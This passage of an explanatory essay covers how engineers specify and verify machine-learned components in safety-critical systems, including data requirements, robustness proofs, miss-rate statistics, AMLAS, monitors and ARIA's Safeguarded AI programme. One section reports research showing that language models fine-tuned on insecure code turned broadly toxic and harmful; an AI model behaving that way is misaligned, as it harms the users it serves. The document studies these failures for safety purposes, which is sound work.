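| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. Networks with nearly equal scores also made different mistakes. On average, two of them gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

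Pixelation cut average accuracy by 56 points, far more than an unlucky seed did. The comparison between seeds is still the clearest evidence for the family-of-functions argument, because the networks had the same architecture, data and procedure. An engineer who had recorded all three could not have predicted which networks would cope best with pixelated images.

The experiment is from 2020, and larger networks have since replaced ResNet-50 for many purposes. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection. These were more accurate on every test, but their accuracy still varied from copy to copy, less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images (0.8 points) and more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points).

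A medical example is closer to the braking system. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type. A carmaker that switched to a new camera could have the same problem.

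Training data can also favour the wrong function. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds would tend to share such a defect, so neither comparing them nor inspecting the architecture diagram would reveal it.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Developers often continue training a network after its first release, which replaces one member of the family with another. A small amount of this fine-tuning can change the network's behaviour on subjects far from those in the new data.

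Betley and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. They took language models already trained to behave safely and fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

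Fine-tuning of this kind changes a network's weights but not the functions its architecture can represent. A structural model that was accurate before fine-tuning would therefore still be accurate afterwards, but it would not show that the assistant had become unsafe.

The control experiments show that even a note about the new data might not be enough. The broad change did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material. The note "fine-tuned on code with vulnerabilities" would have described both the harmful data and the harmless educational data.

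Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven across test questions. They also varied the learning schedule, which controls how training adjusts the weights over time, to see whether the same data could produce a better-behaved model. They found no strong example of a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved better in general. Here the data seem to have mattered more than the schedule, whereas in the image experiment changing only the seed made a difference. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the same influence will matter most for every component.

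### Is ordinary software any different?

A block diagram doesn't determine the behaviour of ordinary software either. A box labelled "Radar channel" could contain a program that wrongly multiplies distance by closing speed, and the diagram wouldn't show the error. If structural models are incomplete for all software, singling out learned components may seem unfair.

The difference is in what engineers can read inside each component. For the radar channel, a programmer turns the two-second rule for an imminent collision into `distance < 2.0 * closingSpeed`. A reviewer can compare this line with the rule and would notice if the programmer had typed `>`. The line also covers every distance and speed, including untested ones.

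The detector also has source code, but that code only multiplies and adds numbers in the order the network's layers require. The same code could run a network that recognises tumours. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) therefore call a network's architecture a "generic execution layer" in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, and Koopman and Wagner (2016) describe a machine-learning system as "just a framework" in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*.

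The detector's weights contain everything it has learned about pedestrians. They are as exact as source code, and engineers could attach the whole file to the system model, though the system model would then describe only that one network. But a reviewer would find no line in the file to compare with the requirement. BERT, a language model used in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, has 340 million parameters, and current models can be far larger. Developers usually know how a trained component responds to inputs it has already seen, as Koopman (2018) points out, but they have to run it to find out how it responds to at least some others.

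Engineers can misunderstand a requirement even when the code is readable. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells the case of a chemical reactor whose computer had to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers meant physical quantities such as temperature, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Someone could have found the mistake before the accident by asking what the phrase meant and comparing the answer with the code. Engineers cannot make a similar comparison between the requirement "report pedestrians" and a learned component's file of weights.

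### Structure recovered from the weights

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside trained networks. If they could find one group of units that responds to legs and another that responds to bicycles, engineers might add each group to the system model as a part and check it separately.

Researchers have found useful information inside networks. Zhang and colleagues recorded language models' activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates from an input, before the harmful fine-tuning. The activations for the test questions alone were enough to predict how well the models would score on particular questions afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar ways. An architecture diagram lacks this information about behaviour, but engineers could not turn a statistical relationship like this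 into a list of parts with known functions.

Even a complete list would describe the structure that training happened to produce. Salay and colleagues warn that this structure can change arbitrarily if engineers retrain the network on slightly different data. Engineers choose a designed structure, by contrast, before they build the system, and can reject an implementation that departs from it.

The internal structure can differ even when the behaviour does not. A single unit could not warn that exactly one sensor has found something, but three units can, in at least two ways:

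| | First unit | Second unit | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x1 or x2 | x1 and x2 | First unit on, second off |
| Network B | x1 but not x2 | x2 but not x1 | Either unit on |

Both networks have the same connections and give the same output for all four combinations of inputs. An engineer who had found the "and" unit in network A and built a safety argument on it would find no such unit in network B.

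Recovered structure also lacks the reasons behind a design. Shaw reports that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to recover designs from source code. The tools mostly found the modules and their dependencies, but mostly missed the abstractions that had led programmers to choose them. Nobody chose the internal parts of a trained network, so there may be no design decisions to recover.

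Interpretability can still help engineers find faults in a particular network. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, describes a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It calls for better explanation methods so that engineers can detect such shortcuts. Like a test report, such an explanation is evidence about one set of weights, so it goes out of date when the network is retrained.

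### Where the V-model breaks

Safety engineers often plan development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to architecture, components and code. They then work back up the right side, testing each level against the matching description on the left. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows this V-model. It assumes that engineers can fully specify each component's behaviour and check every refinement against the level above.

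In the braking system, the radar channel fits this scheme, from the braking requirement down to a line of code. For the detector, the system requirement leads to the requirement "report whether the image shows a pedestrian", which should then be refined into a rule for recognising a pedestrian. Without such a rule, the refinement goes straight from that requirement to the detector's weights.

Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete rule for a category such as "pedestrian", because people can define such categories only partly by rules and also need examples. They suggest using partial rules where possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall could filter out some false alarms, but it would not distinguish a pedestrian from a bollard.

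Training data serve as the specification for a learned component. Koopman and Wagner call them the "de facto requirements", and Banks and Ashmore, in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, likewise hold that they capture the requirements a trained algorithm should satisfy. But a set of images specifies the right answer only for those images. If it contains no children in raincoats, a reviewer cannot tell from the set whether the engineers left them out deliberately or never thought of them. Successful training does not verify the detector either, because training adjusts the weights to fit the same examples that serve as the specification.

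The missing rule also makes faults harder to correct. If the radar channel fails a test, a programmer can find and change the faulty line, then work out which other functions use it. If the detector misses children in raincoats, the team can add suitable images and retrain it, but this may change any of the weights, so the earlier test results no longer apply. According to Salay and colleagues, this instability makes parts of an earlier safety assessment hard to reuse.

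According to Shaw, Koopman argued in 2026 that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. A stronger reason seems to be that engineers have no written description of a pedestrian to check a detector against, and they would still lack one if the detector were perfectly repeatable. Engineers already allow for parts that fail at random, such as sensors, and a network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time it receives the same image.

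The V-model as a whole may still be usable with changes. The National Academies say that engineers need to change it, but their version keeps its three phases. Engineers would specify operating scenarios and training data on the left, collect the data and train the network at the bottom, and have a separate team test it with separately collected data on the right. The upper levels can stay much as they are, since engineers can still trace the requirement "report pedestrians" to the hazard of hitting one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) similarly treats ISO 26262's rules for software safety requirements as partially applicable, and adds requirements on the data to supplement an incomplete behavioural specification.

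How much of the V model still applies depends on how engineers divide up the system. Salay and colleagues discuss a network that converts raw sensor data directly into steering commands, without a separate lane detector or route planner. Such a design has no intermediate components for which engineers can write requirements, and Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage it. In the braking system, only the pedestrian detector is learned. Engineers can refine and review the radar channel, the brake controller and the connections in the usual way, but they need another kind of specification for the detector.

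## What can be specified about a learned component?

Although nobody can write down the rule for recognising a pedestrian, engineers can set requirements on the detector's data, list the conditions it has to work in, state mathematical properties of the trained network, limit how often it may fail, and add a monitor with a fallback. Most of these specifications need numbers, which have to come from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle.

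### One requirement from vehicle to network

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The example starts with a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves unspecified. Dividing this limit by the number of signs the car is likely to pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many frames, and the car needs room to stop, so the engineers work out in how many frames the network must detect the sign, and from how far away.

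| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Miss no more than a set number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Component | Detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres |
| Network | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Data | Contain equal numbers of images of each road sign, among other things |

Two more component requirements limit false detections to 1% of frames and errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres. Mean average precision covers all three concerns in one score, combining the share of signs the network finds, the share of its detections that are right, and how well its boxes overlap the real signs.

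The step from the component requirement to the network requirement is the weakest. Suppose every test image shows a stop sign within 80 metres, and a network finds 90% of the signs, with perfect bounding boxes and no false alarms. Its average precision of 0.90 meets the network requirement, but its detection rate of 90% falls short of the 95% in the component requirement.

Hawkins asks engineers to justify the threshold of 0.90, but describes the check only for the 1.2-metre position limit. Engineers are to show that a box too inaccurate to meet the network requirement also breaks that limit. They need to know that a network which meets the requirement also keeps within 1.2 metres, and this check does not establish that.

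The wording is also ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that more than 99% of such frames must have no false detection, but read literally, it could also allow false detections in 98% of them.

### Requirements on the data

Data requirements state what the images must contain and how people must label them. Hawkins uses four criteria from AMLAS, the University of York procedure that SMIRK's developers followed.

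| Criterion | Requirement in the stop-sign example | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show only UK road signs | Used images from German roads and a different camera, and removed signs not found in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
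| Balance | Equal numbers of images for each sign | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit images |
| Completeness | Images cover every viable combination of listed conditions | Found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

In a system model, each of these can be a requirement linked to the network requirement it supports. If every image is labelled with its sign and weather, a program can count the images in each category. The program cannot verify the labels, so people have to check a sample.

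Engineers can satisfy such requirements without achieving what the requirements are for. The engineers balanced the wildlife signs by changing the categories, so the network can no longer learn to tell a deer warning from a cattle warning. Germany drives on the right, so most signs in the German images stand on the opposite side of the road from signs in the UK. None of the relevance checks covers this difference. The engineers accepted the different camera because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical, but D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with retinal networks shows how much a new camera type can matter.

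Completeness is the hardest criterion to meet. Hawkins lists six conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

These allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per sign, which is fewer than the number of combinations. Some combinations are not viable, and the engineers fill gaps in the rest with synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. The evidence for heavy rain therefore depends on how closely the generated rain resembles real rain.

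### The operating domain

The same list of conditions also specifies the operating domain, and nobody has reason to trust the component outside it. Hawkins distinguishes the state of the world, such as rain, from the form of the input, such as an image's size and resolution. A program can easily check an image's resolution, but checking for "medium" rain requires a definition, such as a range in millimetres per hour, and a sensor that can measure rainfall.

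In SysML v2, an engineer can write the domain as an assumption within a requirement. For SMIRK, this could be `assume constraint { daylight and speed <= 70.0 and pedestrians <= 1 }`, with the three names defined elsewhere in the model. If the assumption is false, as it would be at dusk, the requirement counts as met whatever the car does.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes building up the domain in pieces, each represented as a tree of conditions. Engineers start with a simple case, such as a sunny motorway, and change one condition at a time. They attach performance requirements to each piece and merge the pieces until they cover the whole domain. They also record the conditions they have judged irrelevant, such as air temperature for a lane detector, so that a reviewer can question the judgement.

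A program can check whether the pieces cover every listed condition, but it cannot find a condition that nobody listed. If the list omits low sun reflected from a wet road, the coverage check still passes.

### Properties of the trained network

Engineers can also prove things about a particular set of weights. The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the answer. If *x* is an image that the detector correctly classifies as showing a pedestrian, and *f* is its score for "pedestrian", the property is:

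for every image *x′*, if no pixel of *x′* differs from *x* by more than ε, then *f*(*x′*) > 0

A toy detector takes only two pixels and computes the score *f* = 3*x*₀ − 2*x*₁ − 0.8. For the image (0.50, 0.30) the score is 0.10, so the detector reports a pedestrian. With ε = 0.01, the worst change lowers the first pixel and raises the second by 0.01 each, which reduces the score to 0.05. The detector still reports a pedestrian, so the property holds. With ε = 0.03, the image (0.47, 0.33) is a counterexample because its score is −0.05.

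VNN-LIB is a language for such properties, and developers of verification programs use it in their annual competition. It builds on the input language of SMT solvers. A separate file, usually in the ONNX format, holds the network. For the toy detector and ε = 0.01, the property is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.49))
(assert (<= X_0 0.51))
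(assert (>= X_1 0.29))
(assert (<= X_1 0.31))

(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The first four assertions describe the permitted images. The last negates the property the engineer wants, as in the SMT check of the braking requirement, so "unsat" means that no permitted image changes the detector's verdict. Vehicle, a higher-level language, lets engineers write properties with named quantities and compiles them into queries for a verifier.

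A real network is much harder to check than the toy because many of its units switch on or off depending on the image. At worst, each of these units doubles the number of cases to check. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, report that these methods do not yet scale to the networks in many industrial applications.

They also warn that small changes to pixels may have little meaning for safety. No driver asks whether the detector can tolerate a change of 0.01 in every pixel, but fog is a real concern. Engineers can describe fog with a single number, for example by blending every pixel with white:

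*x′* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε

The haze level ε ranges from 0, where the image is clear, to 1, where it is blank. The DeepCert method tests or verifies networks against changes of this kind. In Hawkins's use case, the chosen network keeps its average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. To use this result, the engineers still have to find out what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5. Hawkins wants the component to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, which would also require measuring how well drivers perform.

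Robustness alone does not make a detector useful. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust, and one that misses a child in a raincoat may still miss the child when the image changes slightly. A robustness proof also covers only the neighbourhoods of the images that the engineers chose.

### How many encounters does a low miss rate need?

A probabilistic contract limits how often a component may fail, provided that stated assumptions hold. Suppose the braking system's contract requires the detector to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and the carmaker wants 95% confidence in this. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.)

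If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector at the limit, with *p* = 0.0001, should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 29,956

The team therefore needs about 30,000 encounters with no miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters.

The encounters must be independent, so images from the same encounter can't be counted separately. If each encounter lasts five seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, 30,000 images come from only 600 encounters. If the component misses none of them, the test supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 200, which is fifty times weaker than the contract requires.

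The encounters also have to resemble the ones the car will meet. Suppose it rains in 1% of encounters, and the detector and radar have these miss rates:

| | Detector | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Rain | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.0000995 | 0.00995 |

The detector barely meets its contract on average, although it is a hundred times worse in rain. If the team tested it only in clear weather, it would have a 22% chance of passing the 30,000-encounter test, and the result would not show how it performs in rain.

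### Two channels in the rain

In SMIRK the detector runs only after the radar has found something, so a miss by either one prevents braking. With these rates that would happen in about 1% of encounters. If the designers instead let either channel trigger the brakes, the car would fail to brake only when both miss.

Multiplying the average rates suggests that this happens in about one encounter in a million:

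0.0000995 × 0.00995 ≈ 0.00000099

But rain affects both channels at once. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the correct calculation is:

0.99 × 0.00005 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.5 ≈ 0.000025

The car therefore misses about 25 pedestrians in a million, about 25 times as many as in the first calculation. About 99% of these misses happen in rain. A diagram with two parallel channels looks the same whichever figure is right, so a safety argument that cites the diagram as evidence of redundancy could easily rely on the wrong figure.

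A separate contract for rain would expose the problem. In SysML v2, an engineer who had added `raining` to the braking system could write:

```
requirement detectorInRain {
    subject system : BrakingSystem;
    attribute missRate : Real;
    assume constraint { system.raining }
    require constraint { missRate < 0.01 }
}
```

The team needs about 300 rainy encounters without a miss to support this at 95% confidence, and it would expect about that many rainy encounters in a random sample of 30,000.

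Somebody types in the listing's `missRate`, and nothing in the listing connects it to how often the detector fails. A SysML v2 constraint is true or false of one system, whereas a miss rate describes a large collection of encounters. The split by weather may also be too coarse, because drizzle and a downpour could affect the two channels differently, and the same error would then reappear within "rain".

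### From a flight to a single image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a network's permitted miss rate from an aircraft safety objective. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Under the safety assessment, the learned component may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

The network examines twelve images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the component raises the alert if at least six contain a detection. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

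P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. The probability of failure reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai chooses a stricter limit of 0.1 per image, which lowers that probability to about 0.00005. So a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

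Pai also calculates that the team needs at least 26,393 independent test images to be 99.9% confident that the measured error rate is within 0.012 of the true one. This supports a much weaker claim than the similar number of encounters (30,000) for the pedestrian detector, because the permitted error rate is about 10% instead of 0.01%.

The main difficulty is the assumption that misses on different images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false. Consecutive images of the same sign are very similar, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. Suppose that fog hides the sign completely in one taxi operation in ten, and the network never misses otherwise. The miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but the component fails in 10% of operations, 500 times the limit.

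Pai answers that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the component with realistic, correlated images. This answer is sound as long as they test both the limit for single images and the original limit for the whole component. By the same reasoning as for pedestrians, testing the original limit would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a failure, so the calculation for single images guides the design but saves little testing.

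The method does not yet cover false alarms. Pai assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign and accepts that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

### A traceable chain and its broken links

The 2025 case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues concerns a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. They point out that an ordinary requirement such as "when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions" has no place for a failure rate. Their template adds fields for the context, the quantity to measure, the number of consecutive inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. SMIRK's limit on consecutive misses would fit it well:

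> [Rural road in clear daylight] [When a pedestrian is in range,] [the number of missed images] SHALL [not exceed] [one] [in five consecutive images,] [with a failure probability of at most 1%] [at 95% confidence].

(The confidence is an addition for this example.)

The case study traces requirements through several levels. The car must leave the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours. The perception system's estimate of the car's position must therefore not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a similarly small probability of failure. From this, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive requirements on the network's accuracy and on the precision of its lane positions.

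The links to the network are weaker than they look because its requirements rest on two incompatible limits. The calculation gives a maximum failure rate of 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. The final accuracy requirement is only 0.889, a "practical lower bound" that reflects test results and safeguards elsewhere in the car. This allows four times as many failures as the calculation does, yet the requirements on false and missed detections still use the 0.027 limit.

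The calculation is doubtful. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that failures become 5% more likely with each frame. The limit of 0.027 appears to come from multiplying together the failure probabilities for 143 frames, but the values exceed 1 after about 75 frames, so they cannot be probabilities. The full derivation is left to a later paper.

Another requirement limits the mean squared error of the lane positions to 0.66 metres, but squared distances are measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres it should enforce. A tool could catch this mistake using SysML v2's library of quantities and units.

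These faults are visible because the case study records where each number comes from. If it had given only the final accuracy of 0.889, a reviewer would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor lets engineers specify what the system does when the learned component is likely to be wrong, even if they cannot specify the right answer. In Hawkins's use case, a step before the network rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels. A rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The behaviour is easy to model:

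```
state def BrakingModes {
    entry; then normal;
    state normal;
    state fallback;
    transition first normal accept ImageRejected then fallback;
}
```

A model checker can confirm that every rejection leads to the fallback, but testing has to establish whether the monitor rejects the right images. In the two-channel example, if a monitor recognises 90% of the rainy encounters and the fallback prevents every collision in those, the number of missed pedestrians drops from about 25 to about 3 in a million encounters. But if the monitor also mistakes 1% of clear encounters for rain, more than half of its rejections are false alarms, and a driver who gets used to them may switch the system off.

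The fallback must also be safe. If a car brakes hard on a busy road because an image was rejected, another car might hit it from behind.

Paterson and colleagues also want monitors to compare a component's performance in use with its safety requirements. Missed pedestrians are difficult to monitor because the car usually has no second source that can confirm whether the detector is right. If the radar tracks an object that the detector does not report, the object may be a pedestrian or a bollard. A monitor can more easily check for conditions associated with errors, such as darkness, and engineers can review recordings later.

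They distinguish this monitoring on the road from a slower kind, in which an organisation checks whether the safety requirements are still suitable. During the deployment of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, people found a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could correctly recognise cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that checked only classifications would have missed this.

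### Recording uncertainty in SysML v2

Ordinary SysML v2 models have no standard way to record that rain makes both channels unreliable. OMG has a separate standard for describing uncertainty, called Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM). Zhang, Li and Yue (2026), in *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*, propose an extension that brings its terms into SysML v2. In their notation, the rain problem might look like this:

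```
«IndeterminacySource<nd>» part weather : Weather {
    «IndeterminacySpecification» constraint raining {
        isRaining == true }
}
«Uncertainty<ocr, epi, subj>» action detectorMiss {
    «IndeterminacySpecification» ref ::> weather.raining;
}
«Uncertainty<ocr, epi, subj>» action radarMiss {
    «IndeterminacySpecification» ref ::> weather.raining;
}
```

The first element marks the weather as a source of uncertainty, with `nd` for non-determinism. The other two are events that may or may not occur (`ocr`). The label `epi` means the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than chance, and `subj` means it reflects the engineer's judgement. Both misses refer to the same constraint, so a query could reveal that the two channels share a weakness. Engineers can also add measurements, link an uncertain event to its effects and assign a risk level.

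Zhang and colleagues applied the extension to seven published SysML v2 models totalling 3,685 lines. They marked 115 elements as uncertain and 91 as sources of uncertainty. Eighty-seven of the sources had the label "non-determinism", often for a component or port that either works or does not. Only one uncertain element was an attribute, a wheel diameter with a tolerance of 1.5%. Describing a learned component as either working or broken is not enough, because a detector without faults still misses some pedestrians.

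Nearly half of the uncertain elements came from a model of a spaceship in an online game. The extension's developers did all the annotation, so the study shows that the notation can express many kinds of uncertainty, but not that other engineers would find more problems by using it. The developers say its value for tracing how uncertainty spreads still needs evidence.

Careful labels do not guarantee a correct model. In one of the paper's own examples, a cruise control system, a blocked radar prevents a signal from reaching the part that makes decisions, but in the model, receiving that signal triggers the transition for this failure.

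### The six stages of AMLAS

Requirements on data, robustness and failure rates are easier to assess when an argument connects them. AMLAS provides such an argument in six stages that run alongside the component's development. Each stage has an argument pattern, a piece of GSN with blanks in curly brackets for engineers to fill in.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Main claim in the argument pattern |
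|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component, the system and its environment, and give the component its safety requirements | The component meets those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into requirements on the network's performance and robustness | The translation is valid, and the network meets the result |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are sufficient |
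| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks, record the decisions and select one | The development of the network is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Test the network independently and prove properties where possible | The network meets each requirement on unseen data |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network on its final hardware, test it there and monitor it in use | The component still meets its safety requirements |

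In the first pattern, the top goal is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". For the braking system, an engineer would replace "{ML component}" with "The pedestrian detector" and attach descriptions of the car and its operating domain. The pattern also states the easily overlooked assumption that the safety analysis of the whole system has identified the right requirements for the component.

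In the second stage, experts review the translated requirements, or engineers simulate a system that obeys them. Either method might have caught the network that finds only 90% of stop signs. The third stage produces evidence that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.

Training in the fourth stage usually gives several networks that pass the internal tests. In the stop-sign example, engineers compare how often each network misses signs and raises false alarms, and choose one for which neither error can be reduced without increasing the other. They must record why they prefer one balance to another. In the fifth stage, the chosen network is verified on data that its developers do not control and that deliberately contain more of the difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If the engineers use a formal proof, they must also justify that the proved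 property represents the intent of the safety requirement. A reviewer could cite this part of the pattern to object to a robustness proof for a network that always answers "pedestrian".

Deployment can change the component even if nobody retrains it. A small computer in a car may need a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the engineers have to repeat the verification on that computer. According to Paterson and colleagues, the same process applies to every later update.

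A tool could report empty brackets in a pattern, but people have to judge whether images from German roads are relevant to a car in the UK. Teams have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and one that recommends treatment for sepsis. For sepsis, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment before they could write requirements for the network.

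These applications show that teams can carry out the process, but not whether it makes systems safer or how it compares with other methods. Its developers designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release, and their paper does not focus on large language models. Hawkins helped develop AMLAS and also wrote the ISO/PAS 8800 use case, which has the same stop-sign example, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

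### "Pedestrian" and the unexpected input

A stop sign is unusually easy to specify because the UK's traffic sign regulations define its appearance, and Hawkins can refer to them in a data requirement. No such document defines the appearance of a pedestrian, and people may disagree about whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a child on someone's shoulders or a person getting out of a car counts as one.

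A carmaker can settle these cases in its instructions to labellers, and an ontology can record that a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. This makes the labels more consistent, but the instructions still refer to people, wheelchairs and bicycles, whereas a verifier needs a specification written in terms of pixels. VNN-LIB can express "every image within 0.01 of this one", but nobody knows how to use it to express "every image that contains a pedestrian".

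The contracts depend on the same judgement, because a miss is counted only if somebody has labelled the image as containing a pedestrian. If the labellers never mark people lying on the road, the detector can miss all of them and still have a measured miss rate of zero.

Unfamiliar inputs are the other large gap. The 30,000 encounters support a claim only about further encounters of the same kind, in the same proportions. If a new type of electric scooter becomes popular, the calculation does not apply to the people riding it. The engineers can add scooters to the operating domain, collect images and repeat the tests, but only after someone has noticed the change. A monitor may catch some unfamiliar inputs earlier. However, if it relies on a trained network, as SMIRK's does, engineers cannot specify its behaviour on unfamiliar images any more completely than they can specify the detector's.

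## Can formal models of the surrounding world support safety guarantees?

Engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Because this requirement concerns events on the road, checking it takes a model of the road as well as the car's pedestrian detector, including where people may walk, how quickly cars slow down and what the radar can miss. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, makes the same point about physical safety in general. A statement about a network's inputs and outputs can express robustness to small changes in an image, but not the absence of harm. The document was the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

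### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper that also has Dalrymple as first author, divides the strategy into three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

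A notebook on the programme, hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch, uses the example of a delayed vaccine shipment whose container is warming up. The world model covers the batch's temperature history and remaining shelf life, the weather, the likely journey times and the replacement stock. An AI planner can continue the journey, pause it in cold storage, change the route or send other stock. The specification includes the rule that the planner must never deliver a spoiled batch. It does not cover cost or delay. The planner minimises these separately, because leaving every batch in cold storage would be safe but would deliver no vaccines.

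"Never" here means "with a probability of at most ε", since no model of weather and traffic can exclude every accident. Dalrymple wants guarantees of roughly this form:

for every starting condition *C* in *I*: P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*

*I* is the set of all plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite. A test covers only the conditions that somebody tried.

Proofs of this kind are hard to find, so under the programme's approach AI systems would search for them and a small, trusted program would check them. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a proof that is easier to check than to find. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every path the system can take, as a pendulum's energy falls through friction. Such a function shows that the system settles down. For complicated systems, researchers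 can train a neural network to represent the function and then check whether it has the required property.

### The programme's change of direction

Dalrymple's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within agreed limits. ARIA divided the work into scaffolding, machine learning and applications, and hoped to demonstrate the gatekeeper in a physical setting such as an electricity grid.

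ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in paying a team to develop the necessary machine-learning capabilities. ARIA cancelled that strand and moved its £18 million to the tools. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also abandoned a planned second call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple now advises the programme.

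The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027 and has two technical areas, tooling and applications. Tooling has four strands:

| Strand | What it is meant to produce |
|---|---|
| Theory | Languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates |
| Infrastructure | Databases in which many AI agents can build and check proofs in parallel |
| Interaction | Tools with which people write and audit models and specifications |
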